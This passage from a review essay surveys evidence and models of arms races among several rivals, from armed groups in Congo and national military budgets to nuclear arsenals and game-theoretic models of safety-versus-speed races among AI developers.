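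Enemies respond to each other and the same local events can affect both, so comparing their fighting directly would not show who was reacting to whom. König and colleagues therefore used rainfall. Heavy rain in an armed group's home area tends to reduce its fighting, since farming pays better, recruits are harder to find and roads turn to mud. If a group fights less after heavy rain in its enemies' home areas, the likely reason is that its enemies are fighting less. The estimates account for rain in the group's own area, lasting differences between groups, and changes that affected all groups in a given year.

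In the preferred estimate, a group's number of events rises by 0.083 with each additional event involving its enemies and falls by 0.114 with each additional event involving its allies. Fighting by neutral groups has almost no effect. A direct comparison without the rainfall method would not have detected the effect of allies.

For an average group, the reaction ratios towards enemies add up to about 0.25, so a moderate increase in fighting shrinks as it spreads. For RCD-Goma, a Rwandan-backed rebel group with 14 enemies, the sum is about 1.2. If all its enemies increased their fighting by the same amount and its allies did not increase theirs, RCD-Goma would increase its own by more than any one enemy had.

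The rainfall method would fail if rain in an enemy's area affected a group in some other way, for instance by changing food prices or driving refugees across the country. König and colleagues argue that regions traded too little for rain in one to affect food prices much in another, and that people fled mostly from violence. A clash between two enemies also counts as an event for both, which could automatically link their totals. When the researchers left a group's own clashes out of its enemies' and allies' totals, the estimated effects kept the same signs. When they used satellite measurements of rain instead of rain gauges, the estimates were less reliable, and some effects of enemies were no longer distinguishable from zero.

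### Simulated interventions

König and colleagues then used the estimates to simulate what would have happened if some groups had left the war or made peace. They reran some of the simulations, allowing the remaining groups to form new alliances and enmities.

| Change | Share of actual fighting | Fall in total fighting, other links fixed | Fall if links can re-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCD-Goma leaves | 9% | 15% | – |
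| All 29 foreign groups leave | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Rwanda, Uganda and their associates leave | 34% | 46% | 33% |
| Rwanda and the Congolese army make peace | 1% | 6% | – |
| All enmities become neutral | – | 65% | – |

The share for Rwanda and the Congolese army counts only fighting between the two. Ending their hostility would have reduced total fighting by about six times that share, because each would have had less reason to fight and their other enemies would have reacted to that. Varying both estimates by one standard error puts this reduction between 4 and 14 per cent, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

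Allowing links to re-form makes a large difference, so a forecast that treats the network as fixed can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. When all foreign groups leave, the remaining groups typically end up with fewer enmities and more alliances. When Rwanda, Uganda and their associates leave, the opposite happens, and over a quarter of the benefit disappears.

Arms embargoes do little to reduce total fighting in König and colleagues' simulations, which represent an embargo as a tenfold increase in one group's cost of fighting. The targeted group typically fights 40 to 60 per cent less, but other groups fight more. The most effective embargo, on RCD-Goma, lowers total fighting by only 3 per cent, and some embargoes raise it.

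Cortes-Corrales and Gorny see this as consistent with their finding that weakening one party shifts effort to other conflicts. But it is weak support for their explanation, because König and colleagues give each group a single effort that serves against all its enemies, so no group in their model can move effort from one enemy to another. A test would need to show whether the groups that reacted to an embargo redirected forces they had been using against the weakened group, which a yearly count of each group's clashes doesn't show.

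### When it matters who wins

A state that fails to dominate its region may care a great deal whether a friend or an enemy does, but contest models usually assume that a loser doesn't care who won. In *Network-Dependent Externalities in Contests*, Boosey and Brown study a single contest in which a loser's payoff depends on who wins.

In their main example, six players stand in a ring and compete for a prize worth 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. A player that loses gains α if one of its two neighbours wins. Each player's effort is then (5 − 2α)/36. If a player instead loses α when a neighbour wins, effort is (5 + 2α)/36. With α = 0.5, each player's effort is 0.111 if its neighbours are friends and 0.167 if they are enemies, compared with 0.139 if it doesn't care which of the other players wins (α = 0).

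Friendly links give players a reason to leave the effort to others. Once α reaches 0.5, there are also equilibria in which every second player around the ring spends nothing and relies on its two neighbours. Hostile links give players more to lose, especially those with many enemies, because any of those enemies might win. In Franke and Öztürk's model, by contrast, a state with more enemies spends less against each of them. The results differ because Boosey and Brown's players each make a single effort to win one prize, so effort that keeps one enemy from winning also helps to stop the others.

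## What data on military spending and nuclear arsenals show

Researchers who study arms races among a few states have no outside source of variation comparable to the rainfall used in the Congo study. They also have few observations. A Richardson model of seven nations contains 42 defence coefficients, seven fatigue coefficients and seven grievance terms, so each nation's equation has eight unknowns. Eleven years of budgets give only ten yearly changes from which to estimate them.

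Smoker (1965), in *Trade, Defence and the Richardson Theory of Arms Races*, reduced the number of unknowns by inferring the strength of the links between nations from trade. He studied the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China, West Germany, Poland and France from 1952 to 1962. For each of the 21 pairs, he used trade patterns to judge how polarised the two nations were. He combined these judgements with a version of Richardson's equations in which a nation reacts less strongly to a rival that is far ahead. The model's results were consistent with actual defence spending, and correlated with it better than those of a model that ignored differences in polarisation. This supports models whose links differ in strength, but it is weak evidence that the seven nations were reacting to one another, because budgets that rise and fall together correlate well with many models.

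Smoker also suggested that governments plan defence budgets for longer or shorter periods depending on the phase of the race, and avoid supplementary budgets when tension is rising. He expected this to increase damping. In Richardson's linear model, delaying a reaction to a rival's arms does not change the final levels of arms, so the advice would help only if some of the tension passed before the next budget.

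### Neighbours and enemies

Later researchers got more observations by pooling data from many countries and assuming that these countries share the same coefficients. In a spatial regression, they typically calculate the average military burden (military spending as a share of GDP) of each country's neighbours and estimate how the country's own burden varies with it. Researchers may define a country's neighbours as those that share a border with it, those within a certain distance, or its enemies.

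In *Arms racing in 'space'* (2007), Goldsmith applied the method to more than a hundred countries in 1991. He found that nearby states spend at similar levels, as theories of arms races predict, though the pattern differs between regions. In *Alliances as Contiguity in Spatial Models of Military Expenditures* (2011), Alejandro Quiroz Flores found a similar correlation among 168 countries in 2000, but pointed out that either conflict or cooperation could produce it. A single year of data also cannot show whether states reacted to each other, since neighbours may spend similar amounts because they share a history or a type of government.

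Yesilyurt and Elhorst, in *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures* (2017), followed 144 countries from 1993 to 2007. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. They found that when the military burdens of all a country's neighbours rise by 1 per cent, its own burden rises by 0.244 per cent in the same year.

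They also compared eight definitions of a neighbour. In one data set, the best definition was a shared land or sea border, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council also reacting to every country. A definition based only on sworn enemies had a probability of practically zero. In a second data set, the leading definition counted countries up to three borders away, about 35 on average, but the ranking was much less clear.

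In *Determining Military Expenditures*, a study of 136 countries from 1988 to 2003, Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008) also found that enemies matter less than neighbours. They distinguished a country's rivals from its wider "security web", which includes neighbours and other powers that affect its security. In the 103 countries for which they used both measures, a doubling of the web's total spending is associated with a military burden about 9 per cent higher. A doubling of the rivals' spending is associated with a further increase of only 0.4 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that countries may copy their neighbours' purchases or respond to the same regional threats.

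Countries differ widely from the average. In the poorest group, the corresponding figures are 29 per cent for the web and 3 per cent for rivals, and both are statistically significant. In the second-richest group, higher spending by rivals goes with slightly lower spending at home. Dunne and colleagues also estimated a separate reaction to rivals for each of 35 countries. Only eight of these reactions were significantly positive, and five were significantly negative.

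Collier and Hoeffler estimated a much stronger effect in *Military expenditure* (2002), using global data for 1960 to 1999. They found that an initial increase by one country leads to final increases more than twice as large in both that country and its neighbour. Dunne and colleagues explain this multiplier with two countries, each of which adds b units for each unit the other spends, and give the effect on the first country as 1/(1 − b), but this is the combined increase of the two. For each unit of the initial increase, the first country's spending rises by 1/(1 − b²) and its neighbour's by b/(1 − b²), so both rise by more than two units only if b is above 0.78. If both countries make the initial increase at once, b need only exceed 0.5. Either value would require neighbours to react very strongly to each other.

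### From yearly reactions to final levels

The coefficients from Yesilyurt and Elhorst also give a rough reaction ratio, in proportional terms. This year's burden depends on last year's with a coefficient of 0.633, on the neighbours' burdens this year with 0.244, and on theirs last year with −0.061. Once burdens have settled, this year's equal last year's, so the final reaction to a lasting 1 per cent rise in all the neighbours' burdens is

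(0.244 − 0.061)/(1 − 0.633) ≈ 0.50 per cent

The denominator, 0.367, serves as the fatigue coefficient. A final reaction below one means that burdens are stable and that a buildup shrinks in percentage terms as it spreads. If every country independently raised its burden by 1 per cent, the reactions would bring the final rise to 2 per cent. The coefficient of −0.061 is indistinguishable from zero, and leaving it out raises the final reaction to 0.66 and the final rise to 3 per cent.

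The result depends heavily on persistence, the effect of last year's burden on this year's. Yesilyurt and Elhorst cite other estimates of persistence, by Goldsmith and by Matthew DiGiuseppe, that range from 0.852 to 0.997. The table illustrates this dependence by keeping the yearly reaction at 0.183 and changing only persistence.

| Persistence | Source of the figure | Final reaction to all neighbours | Final rise after a 1% push everywhere |
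|---|---|---|---|
| 0.633 | Yesilyurt and Elhorst | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| 0.715 | Goldsmith, shared borders | 0.64 | 2.8% |
| 0.802 | Goldsmith, distance between capitals | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.852 | DiGiuseppe, lowest figure | 1.24 | No limit |

Mixing figures from different models does not give a proper estimate, especially since a model that leaves out the neighbours tends to overstate persistence. But all four figures are published, and they range from mild damping to a runaway race. Dunne and colleagues estimated persistence from the same data at 0.60 with one standard method and 0.91 with another. They explain that the first method understates persistence when there are few years of data, and can overstate it when countries with different habits share one equation.

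### Does a Chinese buildup reach Pakistan?

Estimates differ on whether China's military spending affects India's. Robertson, Yuan and Mudiyanselage (2019), in *China, India and the contest for the Indo-Pacific*, found no statistical evidence that Chinese and Indian military spending affect each other, and no independent effect of Chinese spending on other countries' budgets. However, they found that China was rapidly increasing its equipment per soldier, so there could be a technology race that does not show up in budget totals.

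Vadikar and Bhadeshiya (2026), in *A game theory for peace or conflict and peace equilibrium*, modelled China, India and Pakistan together and reached a different result. They found short-run causality in both directions between India and China, but in only one direction between India and Pakistan. In models of this kind, causality usually means that past changes in one country's spending help to predict another's. This could also happen if both countries respond to the same event at different speeds.

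The reaction to China's spending may also have changed sign. *Asia-Pacific Demand for Military Expenditure* (2018) covers 19 countries from 1991 to 2015 and relates amounts of spending rather than burdens. Allies of the United States, a group that includes Pakistan, spent less as China spent more. The other countries, including India and Russia, did the same up to 2001, but from 2002 they spent more as China spent more. The negative reactions might mean, as the article suggests, that these countries did not feel threatened. But its equations do not control for changes that affected every country in a given year. Chinese spending grew by almost 10 per cent a year while Japan's barely grew, and this contrast could produce a negative coefficient even if Japan felt threatened.

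Smith reports evidence of a steady action-reaction pattern in Indian and Pakistani military spending from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues, using data for 1960 to 2020, found that Pakistan's military burden had no significant effect on India's spending. Dunne and colleagues estimated each country separately and found that India's reaction to its rivals was positive but insignificant, while Pakistan's was significantly negative. Each of their country estimates uses at most 16 years of data.

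The worldwide figures from Yesilyurt and Elhorst give one possible estimate of how much a Chinese increase affects India and, through India, Pakistan. Suppose India and Pakistan each have five neighbours, close to the sample average, and react like the average country. The model divides the final reaction of 0.50 equally among the neighbours, or 0.10 each. If China's burden rises by 10 per cent and stays there, India's rises by 1 per cent and Pakistan's, in response to India's, by 0.1 per cent. China spent about four times as much as India in 2015, so India would add only 2 or 3 cents for each extra Chinese dollar.

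But Pakistan also borders China, so the same model predicts that Pakistan will react directly to China and raise its burden by another 1 per cent, ten times the effect that comes through India. That is hard to believe as a reaction to a threat, because China gives Pakistan significant all-round support, as Yuan (2022) describes in *External and Domestic Drivers of Nuclear Trilemma in Southern Asia*. If Robertson and colleagues are right that India does not react to China, Chinese spending has no effect on Pakistan through India. If Pakistan's reaction to India is negative, as Dunne and colleagues estimated, a Chinese increase that alarmed India would lower Pakistani spending. The data therefore do not settle whether the effect through India is positive, negative or zero, and the figure of one hundredth only illustrates what average behaviour would imply.

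### Nuclear arsenals since the Cold War

A nuclear race may not be visible in military budgets, and budgets may also suggest a race that does not exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) compared Indian and Pakistani missile tests and found little correlation between them. Pakistan was building weapons to deter an attack by India's conventional forces, while India was mainly strengthening its deterrent against China. This is consistent with a chain in which India responds to China and Pakistan responds to India. However, Pakistan's nuclear weapons would then be a response to India's conventional forces, so a comparison of the two nuclear arsenals would not show the link.

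In *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (Atlantic Council, 2022), Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon adviser, argues that the United States, Russia and China have mostly not built nuclear weapons in response to one another since the Cold War. He says the United States is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers because they are wearing out. Russia began to modernise before either of the others started a buildup, and its short-range weapons make up for its conventional forces being weaker than NATO's. China was content with a small arsenal for decades while the superpowers held far larger ones.

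Kroenig allows some exceptions. In 2018 the United States responded directly to Russia's short-range weapons and strategy for using them by planning a low-yield warhead for its submarine missiles and a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines. Russia's hypersonic missiles and nuclear-powered drones seem to reflect worry about American missile defences. He also thinks Russia's short-range weapons may be partly a response to China's.

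Kroenig offers four explanations for China's recent expansion. China may want to ensure that enough of its weapons would survive an American first strike, or it may be preparing to target its opponents' nuclear forces. It may want to deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan. Or Xi Jinping may just want an arsenal fit for a superpower. Only the first motive would clearly be a reaction to American weapons, and Kroenig doubts that explanation for two reasons. The United States fielded its national missile defence in 2005, so China would have waited almost two decades to respond. The fixed silos China has been building are also easy targets.

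Kroenig's evidence counts against the idea that rivals closely match each other's arsenals, but Richardson's model does not require matching. A state with a reaction ratio of 0.1 still responds to its rival. The model also makes a state's rate of arming depend on the level of its rival's arms, not on whether that level is rising. Kroenig quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying of the Soviet Union, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." In Richardson's model, a state far below its resting point would also keep building whether its rival built or cut.

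Events since 2022 leave the matter open. China had about 200 warheads when the Brookings project on the strategic chain met, and SIPRI's count for 2026 is about 620. Kroenig is right that a growing American arsenal cannot explain this buildup, because New START meanwhile limited American deployed strategic warheads to 1,550. But if China wanted one warhead for every four American ones, it would build from 200 to 1,000 even while the American stockpile stayed at about 4,000. That goal alone would not explain the timing of the buildup, but a richer economy or greater fear of missile defences and precise conventional weapons could.

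Kroenig expected the United States to need a modest increase in its forces, and thought that whether a three-way race followed would depend on how Russia and China responded. New START limited American forces until February 2026, so there has been little time to see whether he was right. China would have to add nearly 100 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by 2030, the Pentagon forecast that Kroenig also uses. The American increase he recommends would be largely a reaction to China.

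### Why reactions are hard to identify

Governments often arm together because the same event alarms them. Dunne and colleagues found that military burdens in a group of Middle Eastern countries were about 16 per cent higher than usual during the Iraq crises of 1990–91 and 2002–03. NATO and Warsaw Pact members had burdens about 21 per cent higher in the last years of the Cold War. In a regression that ignored these events, the shared increases would look like reactions between neighbours. Controls for each year remove only shocks that affect all countries equally, so a regional crisis can still look like an arms race.

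Military budgets also do not show which rival, if any, a government is arming against. According to *Asia-Pacific Demand for Military Expenditure*, India fought an average of 4.6 internal conflicts a year between 1991 and 2015, and part of its spending presumably went on them. It also matters whether spending is measured as a total or as a share of GDP, known as the military burden. China and Australia had almost the same burden in 2015, although China spent far more. A neighbour that fears Chinese weapons should react to the total, but most spatial regressions use the burden.

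Data are often worst for the countries that most alarm their neighbours. Yesilyurt and Elhorst had to leave out Afghanistan, Iraq, North Korea, Serbia and Bosnia, among others. North Korea's published budget excludes important items, and nobody can convert it reliably into dollars. Observations are few even for the largest powers. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) estimates how America's NATO allies react to changes in its military spending, but not how its adversaries do. Only China and Russia counted as adversaries throughout the study period, which began in 1970, and the Russian figures started in 1990.

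Separating a chain from direct links is harder still. Suppose the United States adds 100 units of arms, China adds 40 and India adds 8. India may be adding 0.2 units for each Chinese unit, or 0.08 for each American unit, or 0.1 for each Chinese unit and 0.04 for each American one. If China always adds 40 units for every 100 American ones, researchers cannot distinguish these cases, however much data they have. They would need a change in Chinese arms unrelated to the United States, which would serve the same purpose as rainfall in the Congo study. Poor data can also create a false direct link. If analysts know American arms accurately and Chinese arms only roughly, a regression will tend to attribute some of China's influence on India to the United States.

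In a spatial regression, the researcher chooses the pattern of links between countries before estimating their strength. *Parameterizing spatial weight matrices in spatial econometric models* reports simulations in which choosing the wrong pattern particularly distorted the estimated effects of one country on another, which are the effects that would show whether a buildup in one country spreads through a chain of rivals.

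### The numbers that would decide amplification

Smith observes that most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type in data on military spending or capability over time. A failed test does not necessarily count against the model, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong measure of arms or the wrong time lag. But researchers can also keep changing these choices until the model seems to work. Smith contrasts the limited evidence for the arms race model with Richardson's statistics on the size and frequency of wars, which later researchers have widely replicated. He suggests that arms races may not follow general laws because they result from particular human decisions, and that the model may be most useful for the questions it raises.

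The thresholds for chains and triangles remain mathematically valid, but applying them requires knowing how each state reacts to each rival, and the spatial studies give only an average reaction across many neighbours. It also requires fatigue coefficients, which researchers know poorly, as the range of persistence estimates shows. These regressions do not estimate what share of a rival's arsenal a government considers threatening, or how large a buildup must be before anyone reacts to it.

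Military planning rules might be more informative than past budgets. Kroenig explains that the United States has traditionally sized its nuclear force by counting targets in adversary countries and assigning warheads to each. Suppose planners assign two warheads to every new missile silo. If each silo holds a missile with one warhead, the reaction ratio is 2, and two rivals following this rule would be in a runaway race. If each missile carries three warheads, the ratio falls to 0.67 and the pair is stable. Kroenig therefore suggests that the United States favour forces that can carry more warheads without creating more targets, and encourage its rivals to do the same.

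## Formal models of AI races with several competitors

In most models of AI races, whoever develops a powerful AI system first wins a prize, and each competitor chooses between speed and safety. Taking fewer precautions speeds up development but makes a disaster more likely, often one that harms every competitor. The outcome is therefore a probability of disaster. Richardson's model has no point at which a rival wins, and its outcome is a level of arms that settles or grows without limit.

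A single prize also links every competitor to every other, because whoever wins it takes it from everyone else. All but one of the models below have this pattern or contain only two players, so they can't show how a race would spread along a chain of competitors.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each of n teams a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than skipped precautions in deciding who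 wins.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The extra danger, also ε, matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, which reduces its expected loss from carelessness but not its expected gain.

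The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 23% | 32% | 45% |

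Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row where the risk is above zero. Information raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble.

More teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception. A third team can make it safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.6 per cent with three. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against two others than against one.

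The finding about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which a lead raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if the gap is large, or abandon caution if it is small. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

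How hostile a lagging state is to the leader also affects whether it will gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, and the laggard cuts corners if it is highly hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance. Otherwise it waits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds that the two states can sometimes avoid a race through a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Neither model covers a state that trails one rival and leads another, as the middle state would in a three-way race.

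### Races in which developers copy success

Evolutionary models assume that developers try a strategy and tend to copy others who do better, rather than calculating the best one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes W rounds of development. Safety precautions reduce a developer's payoff in each round. A developer who skips them avoids that loss and works s times as fast, but loses everything with probability p.

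If the prize is large and can be won soon, each round's cost and income hardly matter. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, while two unsafe ones share it s times as quickly but each keep their share only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better being safe if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 when s is 1.5. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78 for the same s. Between 0.33 and 0.78, developers end up unsafe although all would do better if all were safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range.

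They report similar results for larger races, where mainly the upper limit changes. For two developers, they find this limit by comparing the strategies when a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The same comparison for three developers, with every mix of rivals equally likely, raises the limit from 0.78 to 0.88, and adding a fourth developer raises it to 0.92. The lower limit stays at 0.33, so each extra competitor widens the range in which imitation leads to the worse outcome.

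The recommendation can reverse when the prize is distant. With the payoffs of Han and colleagues and a 50% chance each round that others detect unsafe work, safe behaviour spreads whatever the risk, p. Yet developers would earn more by being unsafe if p were below a third. This calculation counts only the developers' own earnings, so it is a weak argument for risk-taking if a failure would harm other people.

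*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) is the only model here with partial links. It places the same game on networks, where each developer races only against its neighbours. On a square grid where each developer has four neighbours, the results were almost the same as when every developer was linked to every other. Increasing the number of neighbours to eight made no noticeable difference. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour became much less common across almost all combinations of speed and risk. The effect was stronger with clustering, where a developer's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority of developers.

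Developers in these networks copy the behaviour of successful neighbours, but they do not speed up because a neighbour has come under pressure from someone else. The simulations also used populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers. The result depended on the contrast between hubs and small players, and a network of three or four leading companies is too small to have that contrast.

Researchers have also run such races as experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players in a two-sided race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends such a race to more than two companies, with language models as the players. The models' policies were more extreme than people's.

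### Three labs under a shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the effect of a third competitor. It models several labs passing through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to spend on capability research, spends another 5 per cent on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower lab has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it is also exposed to the danger at that level for longer.

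A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all the labs. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize Π. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive the contest is. In the main example, Π is 3B and κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Computing power doubles every six months, and labs discount the future at r = 0.25 per cent a month.

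Let V be the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. If a common rule set the same speed for all labs to maximise their joint value, they would slow down until V fell to r. Labs that race stop slowing much sooner, when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is Nr because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard that its speed creates. The second term reflects the chance of taking the prize from the others. For three labs the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 per cent a month. A racing lab thus refuses any delay that would cut hazard by less than 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

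| Case | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, κ halved | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |

Gan calibrated the model to the row for three racing labs, taking the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and choosing κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model's results are the differences between this row and the others, and they depend on the starting risk. If racing at full speed carries a 25 per cent risk, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a gap of 21 points instead of 69. The calibration fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because delay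 then adds so much exposure to danger that no value of κ makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research.

The rise from 53 to 75 per cent comes entirely from incentives, because Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, a fourth lab makes the others slightly more patient, lowering their threshold from 8.3 to 8.0 per cent a month. Total risk still rises with each additional lab, from one lab up to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

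Requiring more safety work reduces the risk only partly if labs keep racing. If every lab has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, racing labs put the rest into research and the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. In the model, publishing every capability finding immediately would slow labs to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Real publication is late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read it too.

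### When one competitor slows down

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as if the same limit bound all three labs.

The number of labs affects whether rivals slow down when one lab does. For small changes from equal speed, Gan shows that the rivals of a lab that slows down will slow too if Π/B exceeds N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller, where Π is the prize, B is the business each lab keeps anyway, and N is the number of labs. With two labs the threshold is zero, so slowing by one always encourages the other to slow. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with four more than eight times. Speed is therefore a strategic complement between two labs, but adding a third or fourth can make it a substitute.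 When a lab's only rival slows, the lab already has the better odds and gains less from going faster. A lab with several rivals starts with a small chance of winning, so it can gain more from going faster when one of them slows.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, below 1, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm is above it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, both firms do better by keeping level with safety than by racing forever when

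λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety can advance half as fast as the firms can. Together, they are then better off with restraint if the hazard exceeds 10 per cent a year.

Two firms that both prefer joint restraint may still fail to sustain it, because either may gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh compare always racing with pacing, in which the leader pauses at a chosen distance above the threshold until safety or its rival catches up. Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only pacing is when it is high. At intermediate hazard both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

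Other recent models also have only two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a front-runner and one rival, and argues that self-interest could lead both countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China. It asserts that its main result would hold with more players but leaves the formal treatment to later work. Gan's condition is a reason to be cautious about such extensions, because a reaction can change sign when a third competitor enters.

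### Why models disagree about a third competitor

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concluded, contrary to Gan, that a race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer with each additional one. Each player chooses how powerful to make its technology, and the player with the fewest restrictions alone determines the risk of catastrophe. Everyone loses 1 in a catastrophe, and winning is worth at most 1. The chance of winning depends on each player's power raised to an exponent, so with a high exponent a small advantage is nearly decisive.

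With a prize of 0.1 and an exponent of 30, the safest equilibrium has a catastrophe risk of 41.7 per cent for two players. Polborn's formula gives 39.2 per cent for three and 32.0 per cent for five. But the formula only checks whether a player would gain by loosening restrictions slightly, and with three or more players, a larger loosening can be beneficial even when a slight one isn't. Allowing for larger changes raises the figures to about 40.5 and 38.0 per cent. Risk still falls as players are added in this example, but a third competitor lowers it very little.

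The disagreement with Gan is smaller than it looks. Let ρ be the value of the prize relative to what a competitor keeps if it loses the race but survives. In both models, the reward for a little more speed is proportional to

(1 − 1/N) × ρ/(ρ + N)

provided that each lab in Gan's model brings its own fixed hazard. The first factor rises with N, because there are more rivals to take the prize from. The second falls, because each competitor's expected share of the prize shrinks while it still has its own survival to lose.

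| Prize relative to stake (ρ) | Two competitors | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.533 |

A third competitor raises the reward for speed if ρ is above 1 and lowers it if ρ is below 1. Polborn assumes that ρ is at most 1, because almost nobody would accept a 50% chance of annihilation for any prize. Gan uses a ρ of 3, which follows from assuming that the prize is half of the industry's total value when there are three labs. A government that feared extinction would probably be closer to Polborn's case, and a company concerned mainly with its market value would probably be closer to Gan's.

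The models also differ in whose carelessness adds to the danger. In Polborn's model, a newcomer that is no bolder than the others adds none. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters, so a team unlikely to win has little reason to be careful. In Gan's model, the hazards of all labs add up, and in the main version each lab's share of the total shrinks as labs join. This multiplies the expression above by N, so the reward for speed rises with every new competitor, however small the prize.

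The effect of adding a firm also depends on where its resources come from. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, which split their shares between speed and safety. Adding firms then increases both total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer anyway from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it might as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but may lower the risk when there are few firms.

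Most of these results assume equal competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make the race as safe as desired, because a firm with a big lead can be careful and still win. The number of competitors may therefore matter less than the gap between the top two.

### Sabotage and investment in computing power

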